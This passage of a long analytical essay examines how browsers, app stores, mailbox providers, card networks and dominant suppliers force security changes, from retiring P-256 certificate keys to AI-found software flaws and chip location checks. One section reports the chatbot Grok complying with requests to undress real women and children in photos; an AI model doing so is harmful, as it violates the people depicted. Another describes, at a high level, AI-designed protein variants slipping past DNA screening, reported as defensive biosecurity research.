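More than 99% of the affected certificates will expire before the deadline, according to Google's December 2 count. That count excludes certificates issued since then, and the eight owners can keep issuing affected certificates until they switch keys. A 90-day certificate issued after December 15 would still be valid on March 15. Sites usually renew such certificates about a month early, so a CA that switches by mid-January should still replace most of its customers' certificates in time. Switching may be harder for Google Trust Services, because all nine of its elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256. SSL.com has 48 intermediates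 with larger curves and can issue from those.

As of December 6, most of the withdrawal is still a plan.

| Organisation | Done so far | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Reported the weaknesses to the US government | Move their own systems by mid-2027 |
| Google | Announced the rule and contacted the affected CAs | Reject P-256 CA keys in Chrome from March 15, 2027 |
| Microsoft | Set a date for its browser, Edge | Show the same kind of warning from March 15, 2027 |
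| Mozilla | Began working with CAs on alternatives | Move Firefox away from P-256, with no date |
| NIST | Urged a faster move to post-quantum methods | Publish an earlier timetable for retiring older algorithms |

The Microsoft entry comes from Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge and WebView2 to Distrust P-256 CA Certificate Chains* (2026), which adds that the warning will also cover WebView2, the component many Windows programs use to display web pages.

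Google has abandoned big changes to Chrome before, such as its plan to block third-party cookies, but it has fewer reasons to abandon this one. The change doesn't reduce publishers' income, and at least one rival has chosen the same date. A competitor would also struggle to argue that the rule favours Google, whose own CA has the most certificates to move. Google might still delay if a large CA isn't ready, because keeping to the date would then break many sites.

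P-256 will still be on the web in March, even if everything goes to plan. Avesta Hojjati of the security firm Netwrix found that a little more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 site key. Google encourages site owners to replace these keys and, according to Hurst, has warned that it may go further with less notice. An attacker who recovers a site's key can impersonate only that site, while one who recovers a CA's key can impersonate any site. Hurst infers from Google's priorities that the attack is expensive, because otherwise Google would probably have blocked P-256 everywhere.

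Replacing CA keys also doesn't stop attackers from recording traffic now and decrypting it later. That takes the separate move to post-quantum key exchange.

### Why caller ID and driving licences will take longer

Hurst, in *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026), gives three reasons why the web can change fast. Browser makers' root programs can set a deadline and enforce it. Certificates expire quickly and mostly renew automatically. Every browser already accepts the replacements, P-384 and RSA. He argues that a migration slows if any of the three is missing.

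The withdrawal of SHA-1 fits this account. Browser makers could have set an end date at any time, but certificates lasted for years and old devices couldn't read the replacement. The comparison doesn't show which of these two obstacles mattered more, and part of the delay came from the fact that for a long time nobody felt much urgency. Comparisons with the other systems that use P-256 show only how hard a withdrawal looks now, because none of those systems has begun one.

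In the US, the phone company where a call starts attaches a token that signs the caller ID information, and the company that delivers the call verifies the token to check that the call really comes from the number it shows. Sixteen of the 19 root certificates behind this system use P-256, and none of those sixteen expires before 2035.

The organizations that oversee caller ID could set a date for withdrawing P-256. A governance authority makes the rules, an administrator publishes the list of trusted certificate authorities, and the Federal Communications Commission requires companies to take part. But the replacement isn't ready. P-256 is the only signature algorithm that every company must support for tokens, and phone companies' certificates were not allowed to hold P-384 keys until September 2025. A company with a P-384 certificate still can't use it to sign the standard token until every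 phone company's equipment can handle a second signature algorithm. If attackers could forge P-256 signatures before then, a scammer's call could arrive marked as verified.

On the web, eight CA owners can do nearly all the work, while in caller ID every phone company has some to do. This difference may matter as much as Hurst's three conditions, because a deadline is much easier to enforce when only a few specialists have to meet it.

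No single body can set a date for withdrawing P-256 from mobile driving licences. States issue their own licences, and the shops, police forces and airports that check them run their own readers. In North America, an association of motor vehicle agencies publishes a shared list of roots. It could perhaps act like a browser's root program, but it doesn't control the readers. Of the 24 unexpired roots behind these licences, 21 use P-256, although the international standard allows larger curves. Roots last for years, and a forger who recovered a state's root key could produce licences in any name that would pass the check.

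The DNS root, the top of the internet's directory of names, is in a better position because it signs its records with RSA and hasn't started using P-256. But IANA, which manages the root, decided before the NSA's warning to create a P-256 key for it. IANA has scheduled this for April 30, 2027, when Chrome should already have been rejecting P-256 CA keys for more than six weeks.

| System | Can someone set a date? | Do old keys expire soon? | Does software accept a replacement? |
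|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates with SHA-1, 2014 | Yes | No | Not on some old devices |
| Web certificates under P-256 CAs, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caller ID | Yes | No, roots run to 2035 or later | Not for call tokens |
| Mobile driving licences | No single body | No | The standard allows it, readers may vary |
| DNS root | Yes | No | Yes, it already uses RSA |
| Web certificates with post-quantum signatures | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

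The last row covers the web's move to post-quantum signatures, since P-384 and RSA are only stopgaps until a future quantum computer can break them. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, while one made with a common version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, is 3,309 bytes, and a browser receives several signatures each time it connects. Google (2026) wrote in February that Chrome had no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures. Google and its partners are developing a more compact design, called Merkle Tree Certificates, which Google expects CAs to offer in early 2027. Until browsers and servers support that design, Google can't move sites to post-quantum signatures by withdrawing older ones, as it is doing with P-256.

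AI may have found the weakness in P-256, but people had designed, standardised and installed P-384 and RSA long before. Without a ready replacement, browser makers would have had to either keep a weak method or cut off a quarter of the web's certificates. Caller ID could face a similar choice for as long as its tokens depend on P-256. The DNS root can avoid that choice if IANA changes its plan before April 30.

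## Setting conditions of entry: app stores, mailbox providers and card networks

App stores, mailbox providers and card networks can set terms for other firms, much as browser makers do for certificate authorities. A developer needs Apple's App Store to reach most iPhone owners, a company with a newsletter needs Gmail to deliver it, and most American shops need to accept cards.

An app store usually enforces its conditions by rejecting apps that fail its checks. A mailbox provider can degrade service instead, for example by delaying a sender's messages or putting them in the spam folder. A card network can shift liability, so a shop may keep its old card terminal but has to pay for the fraud that a new one would have prevented.

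| Instrument | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse entry | A quick check is reliable, and few important firms fail it | The actor may back down if many firms fail |
| Degrade service | Many firms fail at first, so the penalty has to start small | Firms may put up with a mild penalty |
| Shift liability | The harm is a financial loss, and records show who could have prevented it | Victims outside the system get nothing |

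### Apple's encryption deadline

App Transport Security (ATS), which Apple introduced in 2015, makes an iPhone app use HTTPS with modern settings unless the developer lists exceptions in the app's configuration file. In June 2016 Apple announced that apps submitted to its store would have to support ATS by the end of the year. Shortly before the deadline, it gave developers more time and promised to announce a new date (Engadget, 2016). Apple's *App Transport Security*, a post for developers, still gives no new date.

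Apple had good reason to hesitate. The security firm Appthority examined 200 leading iPhone apps on company devices and found that 97% used exceptions or other weaker settings, according to Loeb (2016). Refusing all such apps would have blocked updates, including security updates, to nearly every popular app. Apple had planned only to ask for a "reasonable justification" for many of the exceptions, and had set no firm date for that.

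A few years later, the security firm Wandera looked at 30,000 iPhone apps that employees commonly used. Nearly 68% had turned ATS off globally, according to Help Net Security's *Two-thirds of iOS apps don’t use App Transport Security*. Apple's reviewers asked for a justification, but a weak one usually seemed to be enough. Advertising networks, including Google's AdMob, recommended turning ATS off so that ads would load. This may explain why only 26% of free apps had it on globally, compared with 46% of paid ones. Google has since narrowed its advice. Its guide *App Transport Security*, last changed in August 2025, tells affected developers to make exceptions only for media and web content.

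An app with ATS off can still encrypt all its traffic, so Wandera's figure doesn't show how much data was exposed. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of three unofficial Iranian app stores, captured traffic from their apps and from the App Store versions of the same apps, and found that HTTPS carried 99.1% of it. Most servers had probably moved to HTTPS for other reasons by then, which would have given Apple much of what it wanted without a deadline.

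The remaining exceptions can still matter. In February 2025 the security firm NowSecure (2025) reported that the iPhone app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, sent sensitive data without encryption. The app had turned ATS off for all its connections. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that anyone with access to a network that carried the data could have read or changed it. Apple's review had let the app through, and it had topped the App Store's download chart in January 2025.

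The Iranian stores also show what users may lose when they leave the official channel. Sanctions keep many Iranian apps out of the App Store, and some people use the unofficial stores to get paid apps free or cheaply. Of 530 apps compared with their official versions, 360 contained a known cracking tool or other sign of piracy. Only 10 of 531 had weaker ATS settings than the official version. Most apps therefore kept their encryption settings, but users had to trust whoever had altered the app. Apple's security rules were not the reason these users left, so the study doesn't show how many people a stricter ATS rule would have driven out.

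### Google Play's version rule

Every Android app declares a target version, the version of Android its developer built it for. Android applies many new protections only to apps with a recent target, so that older apps keep working. For instance, apps that target Android 9 or later cannot make unencrypted connections unless the developer adds an exception. Developers could avoid such protections indefinitely by never raising the target, so Google Play makes them raise it. Google's *An Update on Android TLS Adoption* (Bonné and Brubaker, 2019) explained that from November 2019 the store required all new apps and updates to target at least Android 9.

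The Android version an app targets is a number in its files, so the store can check it automatically. Google keeps raising the minimum. Since August 31, 2026, it has required most new apps and updates to target Android 16. Existing apps that target Android 14 or lower remain available, except to new users whose phones run a later version than the app's target. This spares people who already depend on an app that nobody maintains. Developers could ask for an extension until November 1.

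By December 2019, 80% of Android apps blocked unencrypted traffic by default, as did 90% of those targeting Android 9 or higher. Trend Micro's *Mobile Security* puts the share at the beginning of 2018 at 0%. That starting point makes the rise look more impressive than it was, because Android 9, with its stricter default, only came out in August 2018. Many developers probably did nothing about encryption except raise the Android version their app targeted.

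TechRadar's *Android apps are apparently now more secure than ever* contrasted the 80% with a report that only a third of iPhone apps used ATS. Apple and Google had both set a secure default and allowed exceptions, so the default alone can't explain the gap. The samples differed, and Apple's default came three years earlier, when fewer servers supported HTTPS. Developers who needed an exception in 2015 may have left it in place. Google's default came when fewer apps needed an exception, and its version rule then extended the default to apps whose developers would otherwise have ignored it.

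Developers can still override the default network settings. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (2020) examined 1.3 million apps from Google Play and found about 99,000 files with custom network settings. Almost 89% of the apps with custom settings used ones less secure than the default. If each file belongs to a different app, that is about 7% of all apps. The researchers also tried to publish apps that were open to interception, and found that Google Play did not effectively block them, although Google had said it would.

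### Asking before tracking

Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) combines a technical block with a written rule. Apple announced it in June 2020 but delayed it until April 2021 after strong opposition from developers. An app must ask the user's permission before it can read the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. If the user refuses, the app gets a row of zeros.

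Apple also forbids fingerprinting a phone by details such as its model, language and software version. The phone can't withhold all of these details, because apps need some of them to work. Companies can also do the fingerprinting on their own servers, where Apple can't see it.

Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change in *Goodbye Tracking?*. They examined each app's code, ran the app for 30 seconds without touching it, and recorded what it sent. For the newer versions, they set the phone to refuse all tracking. After leaving out apps that wouldn't run, they had 1,685 pairs.

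| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps sharing the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Tracking libraries in an average app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Tracking domains an average app contacted at first launch | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps sharing the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The technical block worked completely, but apps kept nearly the same tracking software. Lockdown Privacy's *Does it stop third-party tracking?* (2021) likewise found no difference in the number of active trackers, though it tested only ten apps and the company offers a tracker blocker. Neither result means that tracking stayed the same. An app may contact an analytics company just to report crashes, and without a shared identifier that company has more trouble connecting a person's activity in different apps. Kollnig and colleagues thought that smaller data brokers would struggle most, since large companies can still link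 people's activity through the accounts they sign in with.

The researchers found nine apps breaking the written rule. The apps sent details of the phone to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and received an identifier that several apps shared. The researchers told Apple in November 2021. In February 2022 some of the apps were still retrieving the identifier, and others had started encrypting the exchange so that outsiders could no longer read it. A check of about ten apps on newer versions of iOS found no sign of the practice, but the sample was too small to show that it had stopped.

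Apple's privacy labels, which tell users what data an app collects, relied on developers to describe their own apps. Eighty percent of the apps labelled as collecting no data contained at least one tracking library.

Kollnig and colleagues cite reports that advertisers moved some spending to Android and that Apple's own share of advertising on iPhones grew. The effects on developers seem to have been modest. *The Impact of Apple’s App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem* compared Apple's store with Google's and found that the number of iPhone apps dipped but quickly recovered, while fewer apps used software for selling ads. A later four-year study, reported by PPC Land, found almost no change in prices.

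Apple's gain in advertising attracted competition authorities' attention. Apple defined tracking as linking an app's data with data from other companies, so its own advertising mostly fell outside the rule. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to Apple's method. Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law, so other companies had to ask users for consent a second time, while a single refusal was enough to block tracking. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request. Germany's authority had reached a similar preliminary view in February 2025.

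None of these authorities argued that apps should get the identifier without the user's permission. Apple could probably have avoided much of the trouble by designing one prompt that met the legal requirements and using it for its own ads too. But the dispute put the whole rule at risk in Europe, where Apple warned in October 2025 that it might have to withdraw ATT.

### Email from bulk senders

Email has no built-in proof of who sent a message, so anyone can put a bank's address in the "From" line. To add proof, a domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) and have the sending server attach a cryptographic signature (DKIM). The owner can also use DMARC to tell recipients what to do with a message if neither check matches the address in the "From" line.

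Many domains already had some form of email authentication. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5% of 12 million domains. But mailbox providers faced the handicap that Ozment and Schechter described, and couldn't safely reject all unauthenticated mail.

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo reduced the problem by starting with large senders. Google's rules cover anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, encrypt messages in transit and make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing. They must also keep spam reports from users below 0.3% of messages, or fewer than 30 per 10,000.

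Google's penalties depend on the fault. Mail without SPF and DKIM may bounce or go to the spam folder, while a sender with too many complaints or no DMARC record only loses access to help with delivery problems, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google began enforcement gradually, using error messages to tell senders what to fix. In November 2025 it began to reject more of the mail that failed to meet its requirements.

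The rules also make evasion harder. Google adds up messages from all parts of a domain, so a company can't halve its count by sending from two subdomains. A sender who reaches the threshold once counts as a bulk sender permanently, and new domains face faster enforcement. Most importantly, a sender can't switch to a more lenient mailbox provider, because recipients choose the provider. From May 2025, Microsoft applied similar authentication rules at Outlook.com to those sending over 5,000 messages a day. It had first planned to put failing mail in the junk folder but decided to reject it.

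Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures of a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. If both figures describe the same change, Gmail users still received about 143 billion, instead of about 408 billion. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that adopted authentication or a DMARC policy in the first 60 days of 2024. An earlier, looser Gmail requirement had already cut unauthenticated mail by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

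The rules may not have reduced the number of scams people received, because criminals can authenticate a lookalike domain correctly, just as phishing sites obtained valid certificates. The DMARC requirement is also weak, since Google accepts a policy of "none", under which the domain owner doesn't ask recipients to block anything. Authentication does tie a message to a domain, so a provider can punish that domain for complaints without punishing whoever the sender was imitating. Measuring how much this helped would require Google to publish the number of successful scams before and after the rules, including those from authenticated domains and from senders below the threshold. Text message scams would need counting too, since scammers can switch to texting.

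### Chip cards and online fraud

A magnetic stripe always holds the same data, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code can't be used again. But the chip helps only if the bank puts it on the card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. Before October 2015, American banks generally bore the cost of counterfeit cards used in shops, which gave shops little reason to buy new terminals.

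On October 1, 2015, the main US card networks moved the cost of counterfeit card fraud to whichever side had not adopted the chip. The shop's side paid if a criminal used a copy of a chip card at a terminal that read only stripes, and the bank paid if it had never issued a chip. This is close to the standard of due care in Varian's model. The networks didn't have to inspect any shops, because each payment record includes how the terminal read the card.

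The card networks also didn't have to decide which shops should upgrade first. Suppose a terminal costs $300. An electronics shop that expects $10,000 a year in counterfeit fraud will buy one immediately, while a café that expects $20 may reasonably wait. A ban on old terminals would have treated both alike. But criminals can look for shops that have waited. Petrol stations were an obvious target, since replacing pumps was expensive and the networks gave them until October 2017, then extended the deadline to 2020 and finally to April 2021.

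Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded to chip terminals was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. This figure excludes shops without chip terminals and all online purchases, where the buyer types in the card's details and the chip is not used.

The Federal Reserve's figures for US card fraud cover both in-person and remote payments. Remote fraud occurs mostly in online purchases, and also in orders by phone and post.

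| Card fraud, billions of dollars | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 3.68 | 2.91 | −0.77 |
| Remote | 3.40 | 4.57 | +1.17 |
| Total | 7.08 | 7.48 | +0.40 |

In-person fraud fell by a fifth in one year, but total losses rose. They might have risen without the chip too, because online shopping was already growing, and US online retail sales rose by about 15% in 2016. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate without the chip, it would have reached $3.91 billion. The other $0.66 billion would then be fraud that the chip displaced from in-person payments, and the chip's net saving would be $0.11 billion rather than $0.77 billion.

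This estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth. Remote fraud rose by 34%, and if all of that rise would have happened anyway, there was no displacement and the chip saved the full $0.77 billion. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since criminals who could no longer use counterfeit cards had an obvious alternative in online fraud, but it had also been rising before the change. One year is also too short to judge an upgrade that took shops several years.

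The networks could have planned for fraud to move online, because the UK had adopted chip cards about a decade earlier and had also seen remote fraud grow. A network that expects this can introduce stronger checks for online purchases at the same time as chip cards, such as a code sent to the buyer's phone. However, some honest buyers give up when a purchase takes an extra step.

### AI apps that undress people

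App stores have had written rules for AI apps for some time. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. In November 2025 Apple added a rule that apps must tell users, and get their permission, before sharing personal data with an outside company's AI. Like the privacy labels, this rule's effectiveness depends largely on whether developers describe their apps honestly.

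Apps that can undress people in pictures have appeared in both Apple's and Google's stores, even though rules against sexual images should be easier to enforce, since anyone can look at what an app produces. Apple bans overtly sexual material, and Google bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps it found with AI-generated pictures of women. It identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could remove a woman's clothes or show her almost naked. Together the apps had more than 700 million downloads and $117 million in revenue.

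Many of those downloads may have been for ordinary photo editing or face-swapping, so the total is a poor measure of how many people the apps harmed. But the group found the apps with simple searches that either company could have run. After the group contacted them, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google suspended several. The stores also take a commission of up to 30% on many purchases, which gives them some reason not to search thoroughly.

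Testing each image app on synthetic photos before approval would catch careless developers, but determined ones could hide the undressing feature. The study of the Iranian stores found three apps that had passed Apple's review by posing as something harmless, such as a simple web browser. When opened in Iran, they turned into different apps that sanctions would have kept out. An undressing app could use the same trick, so stores would need to repeat the test after release, from ordinary phones in several countries.

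It is harder for an app store to refuse a large app. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photos, and Grok often complied. On January 9, 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. X first limited image generation to paying users. Both apps were still in the stores on January 14, when X said it would stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes.

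The senators argued that leaving the apps in the stores would make a mockery of the stores' rules. But removing X would have cut many people off from a major source of news because of one feature. A lesser penalty would have been easier to impose quickly. The stores could have hidden the apps from search, raised their age rating or refused updates until X disabled the feature. Mailbox providers write down a range of such penalties in advance, so they don't have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off a major sender.

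Shifting liability as the card networks did would be difficult here. A bank notices a fraudulent payment and claims the money back, but a woman may never learn that someone has made a nude image of her, and she has no contract with the store. If the stores removed the apps that make these images, some users would move to websites or open-weight image models, which the stores don't review. Others, particularly teenagers who came across an app in a store search, might not bother. Counting removed apps doesn't show how many users are in each group. Schools and victims' helplines could record which tool people used, so that researchers can compare reports before and after a removal.

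## Changing a product at its dominant supplier

App stores and card networks set terms for products that other firms make. A supplier can change the product itself, so its customers get the fix without choosing it. Cloudflare did this when it gave post-quantum encryption to the websites on its network.

A fix spreads faster if the supplier can change products that customers already own. Chrome downloads its own updates and applies them when the user restarts it, so a fix can reach most users within weeks. A car maker that designs a better brake can usually put it only in new cars. If a product lasts *T* years and owners replace equal numbers each year, the share of units with the fix after *t* years is *t*/*T*. If the number of units in use doubles every year and nobody retires an old one, the share is 1 − 1/2ᵗ.

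| Share of units with the fix after | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones that last 4 years | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Cars that last 15 years | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| AI chips, if the number in use doubles every year | 50% | 75% | 97% |

In the last row, the old chips' share has fallen, but all of them are still running. That is fine if each fixed unit lowers the risk by itself, as an encrypted website does, but a lower share doesn't help much if somebody can do the harm with the old chips alone.

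### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies run each order through software that compares it with the DNA of known toxins and viruses, and their staff review any matches. Only a few firms make this software, so a change to one firm's product can reach many DNA companies.

AI design tools created a gap in this screening because they can alter a dangerous protein so that its DNA no longer resembles anything on the list, even though the protein may still work. While preparing for a 2023 workshop, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft had AI produce such variants and submitted them to four DNA companies. Nearly all the variants passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

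The researchers then borrowed a procedure from computer security. Before publishing anything, they told the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and biosecurity experts in the US government, and worked on patches for the software (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, 2025). *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work, flagging about 97% of them on average. A DNA company that used one of these tools could benefit without knowing anything about protein design.

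In July 2026, much of the same team published a harder test of four patched tools, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the tools still detected the variants reliably without further changes. A third missed too many and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. On short pieces of DNA, the tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. If half the orders were dangerous and a tool made both kinds of mistake equally often, a score of 0.8 would mean an error on one order in ten, and 0.5 an error on one in four. A DNA company's protection therefore still depends on which tool it uses.

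A laboratory experiment with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the patched software. But the software still detects threats by their resemblance to known ones, so better design tools could defeat it. Wittmann and colleagues want software that predicts what a sequence does, but nobody has a version ready for use, so the suppliers will have to keep patching until someone does.

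The patches offer no protection when a company doesn't screen its orders or a buyer owns a benchtop machine that makes DNA. A dangerous customer has every reason to look for a company that doesn't screen, so the share of orders that go through patched software overstates the protection. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* attributes the lack of international action on screening to expense, complexity and governments' reluctance to put their own companies at a disadvantage. The system it describes is free and automatic, which would remove some of the expense.

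### Software flaws found by AI

Software suppliers have far more flaws to fix than the makers of DNA screening tools do. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets companies such as Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month, mostly in their own software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. That count relied on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

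Fixes reach users fastest where one organisation finds the flaw, writes the patch and ships it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Google built a similar system around its own model, Gemini. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. AI also drafts and reviews Chrome's patches and writes tests for them before engineers check the result. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports that Google had patched over 1,800 Chrome bugs in 2026 by late July.

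Users are still exposed between the patch and the update. Chrome's source code is public, so an attacker can study a fix and work out the flaw before users have the new version. Google calls this period the patch gap and is trying to shorten it. Google (2026) said Chrome 152, released in August with 327 security fixes, would roll out over "days/weeks" and that it might withhold bug details until most users had a fix. Faster updates would shorten the gap but leave less time to catch a mistake like CrowdStrike's.

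### Why open-source patches take longer

Much of the software in commercial products comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scans these projects itself and publishes the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
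| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown |

The rows don't form a single sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched only an eighth of those reported to them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that about 6,000 were reviewed in six months. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take more than two years, even if Claude found nothing new.

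Adding reviewers would mostly shift the backlog to the maintainers. They take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and by May some had already asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a careful disclosure process.

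The security firm VulnCheck sees the programme as a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates and only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. It treated the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that label mostly means Claude had found the same flaw twice. The ledger also reveals a flaw's details only after a waiting period, which may explain why it shows fewer fixes than the 629 in Anthropic's total.

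VulnCheck has a stronger point about what counts as a real flaw. Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate includes bugs that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. In October Anthropic began offering projects a faster service that sends reports without human review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published their assessments of 34 such reports. They judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. This is only one project, but it shows how the service can shift the work of checking reports onto maintainers.

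The open-source figures also leave out most of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it, so outsiders can't see how often they do. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The number of patches has grown since then, but outsiders still can't check the figure of 129,000.

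OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Codex Security. In 30 days of beta testing, it reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI later announced that it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases and that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, though the latter figure is not a count of installed patches. In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits began helping open-source maintainers write patches because "discovery alone does not protect users", as OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) put it. Anthropic followed in August with $35 million in credits for open-source security, TNW (2026) reported.

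A finished patch may still not reach many of the devices that need it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library inside billions of devices, that let an attacker forge certificates and pose as a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it, but each device maker then has to add the fix to its own software and deliver the update, and some devices may never get updates. If 80% of makers did this and 60% of their customers installed the update, fewer than half of the devices would have the fix. Chrome mostly avoids this problem because Google controls every step of an update except restarting the browser.

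It is hard to tell how much harm the patches have prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. The others may have been of little use to attackers, or the patches may have arrived in time. A better test would compare break-ins through flaws of similar severity at organisations that installed patches quickly with those at organisations that installed them slowly.

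### AI chips and where they end up

An AI chip depends on several dominant suppliers, which differ in how easily they can be replaced and what they can control. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of those. ASML is the hardest of the three to replace, but it can only decide who gets its machines, spare parts and maintenance. It has no practical way to control what the finished chips do. Nvidia could build a safety feature into its chips, but its customers have more alternatives, because AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei also design chips.

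Governments have made the main decisions about both companies' sales. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld permission since 2019. ASML still sold China many older machines, and more than a third of its 2024 revenue came from there. Chinese manufacturers have used such machines to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip. Refusing to sell EUV machines to China has delayed the arrival of a rival supplier, but it has given China a strong reason to create one.

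The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got around the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because chips are hard to track after they leave the factory. In December 2025 US prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by relabelling them.

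One proposal is for chips to prove roughly where they are. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 4 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 400 kilometres. If a buyer claimed that a chip was in Singapore when it was really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a computer in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds, and the buyer could only make it slower.

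This only works if the key stays inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could use it to answer the check from an ordinary computer in Singapore. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet so that it never answered, but a missing answer would still be useful to inspectors. If a company had bought 10,000 chips and 9,700 answered from the right place, inspectors would know to ask about the other 300.

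At the end of 2025, no American law required such checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require them on advanced chips for export within 180 days of becoming law. That December, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Nvidia's recent chips already contain the kind of secret key these checks need, so software could add the checks to many chips now in use. But smugglers won't install optional software, so catching them would require chips that stop working without a recent check. Probably only new chips would have that feature.

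Such a feature would make Nvidia's chips less attractive to foreign buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that a chip made for the Chinese market could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips could do this and argued that a built-in "kill switch" would help hackers. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the chip. A check that only reports a location is much milder than a kill switch, but a buyer in another country may not trust the supplier to add nothing more.

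The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, whose chips are slower and harder to make in large numbers without EUV machines. The restrictions on ASML therefore help Nvidia keep its customers. If Huawei or another rival catches up, buyers who dislike location checks will be able to switch.

### The last supplier of leaded petrol

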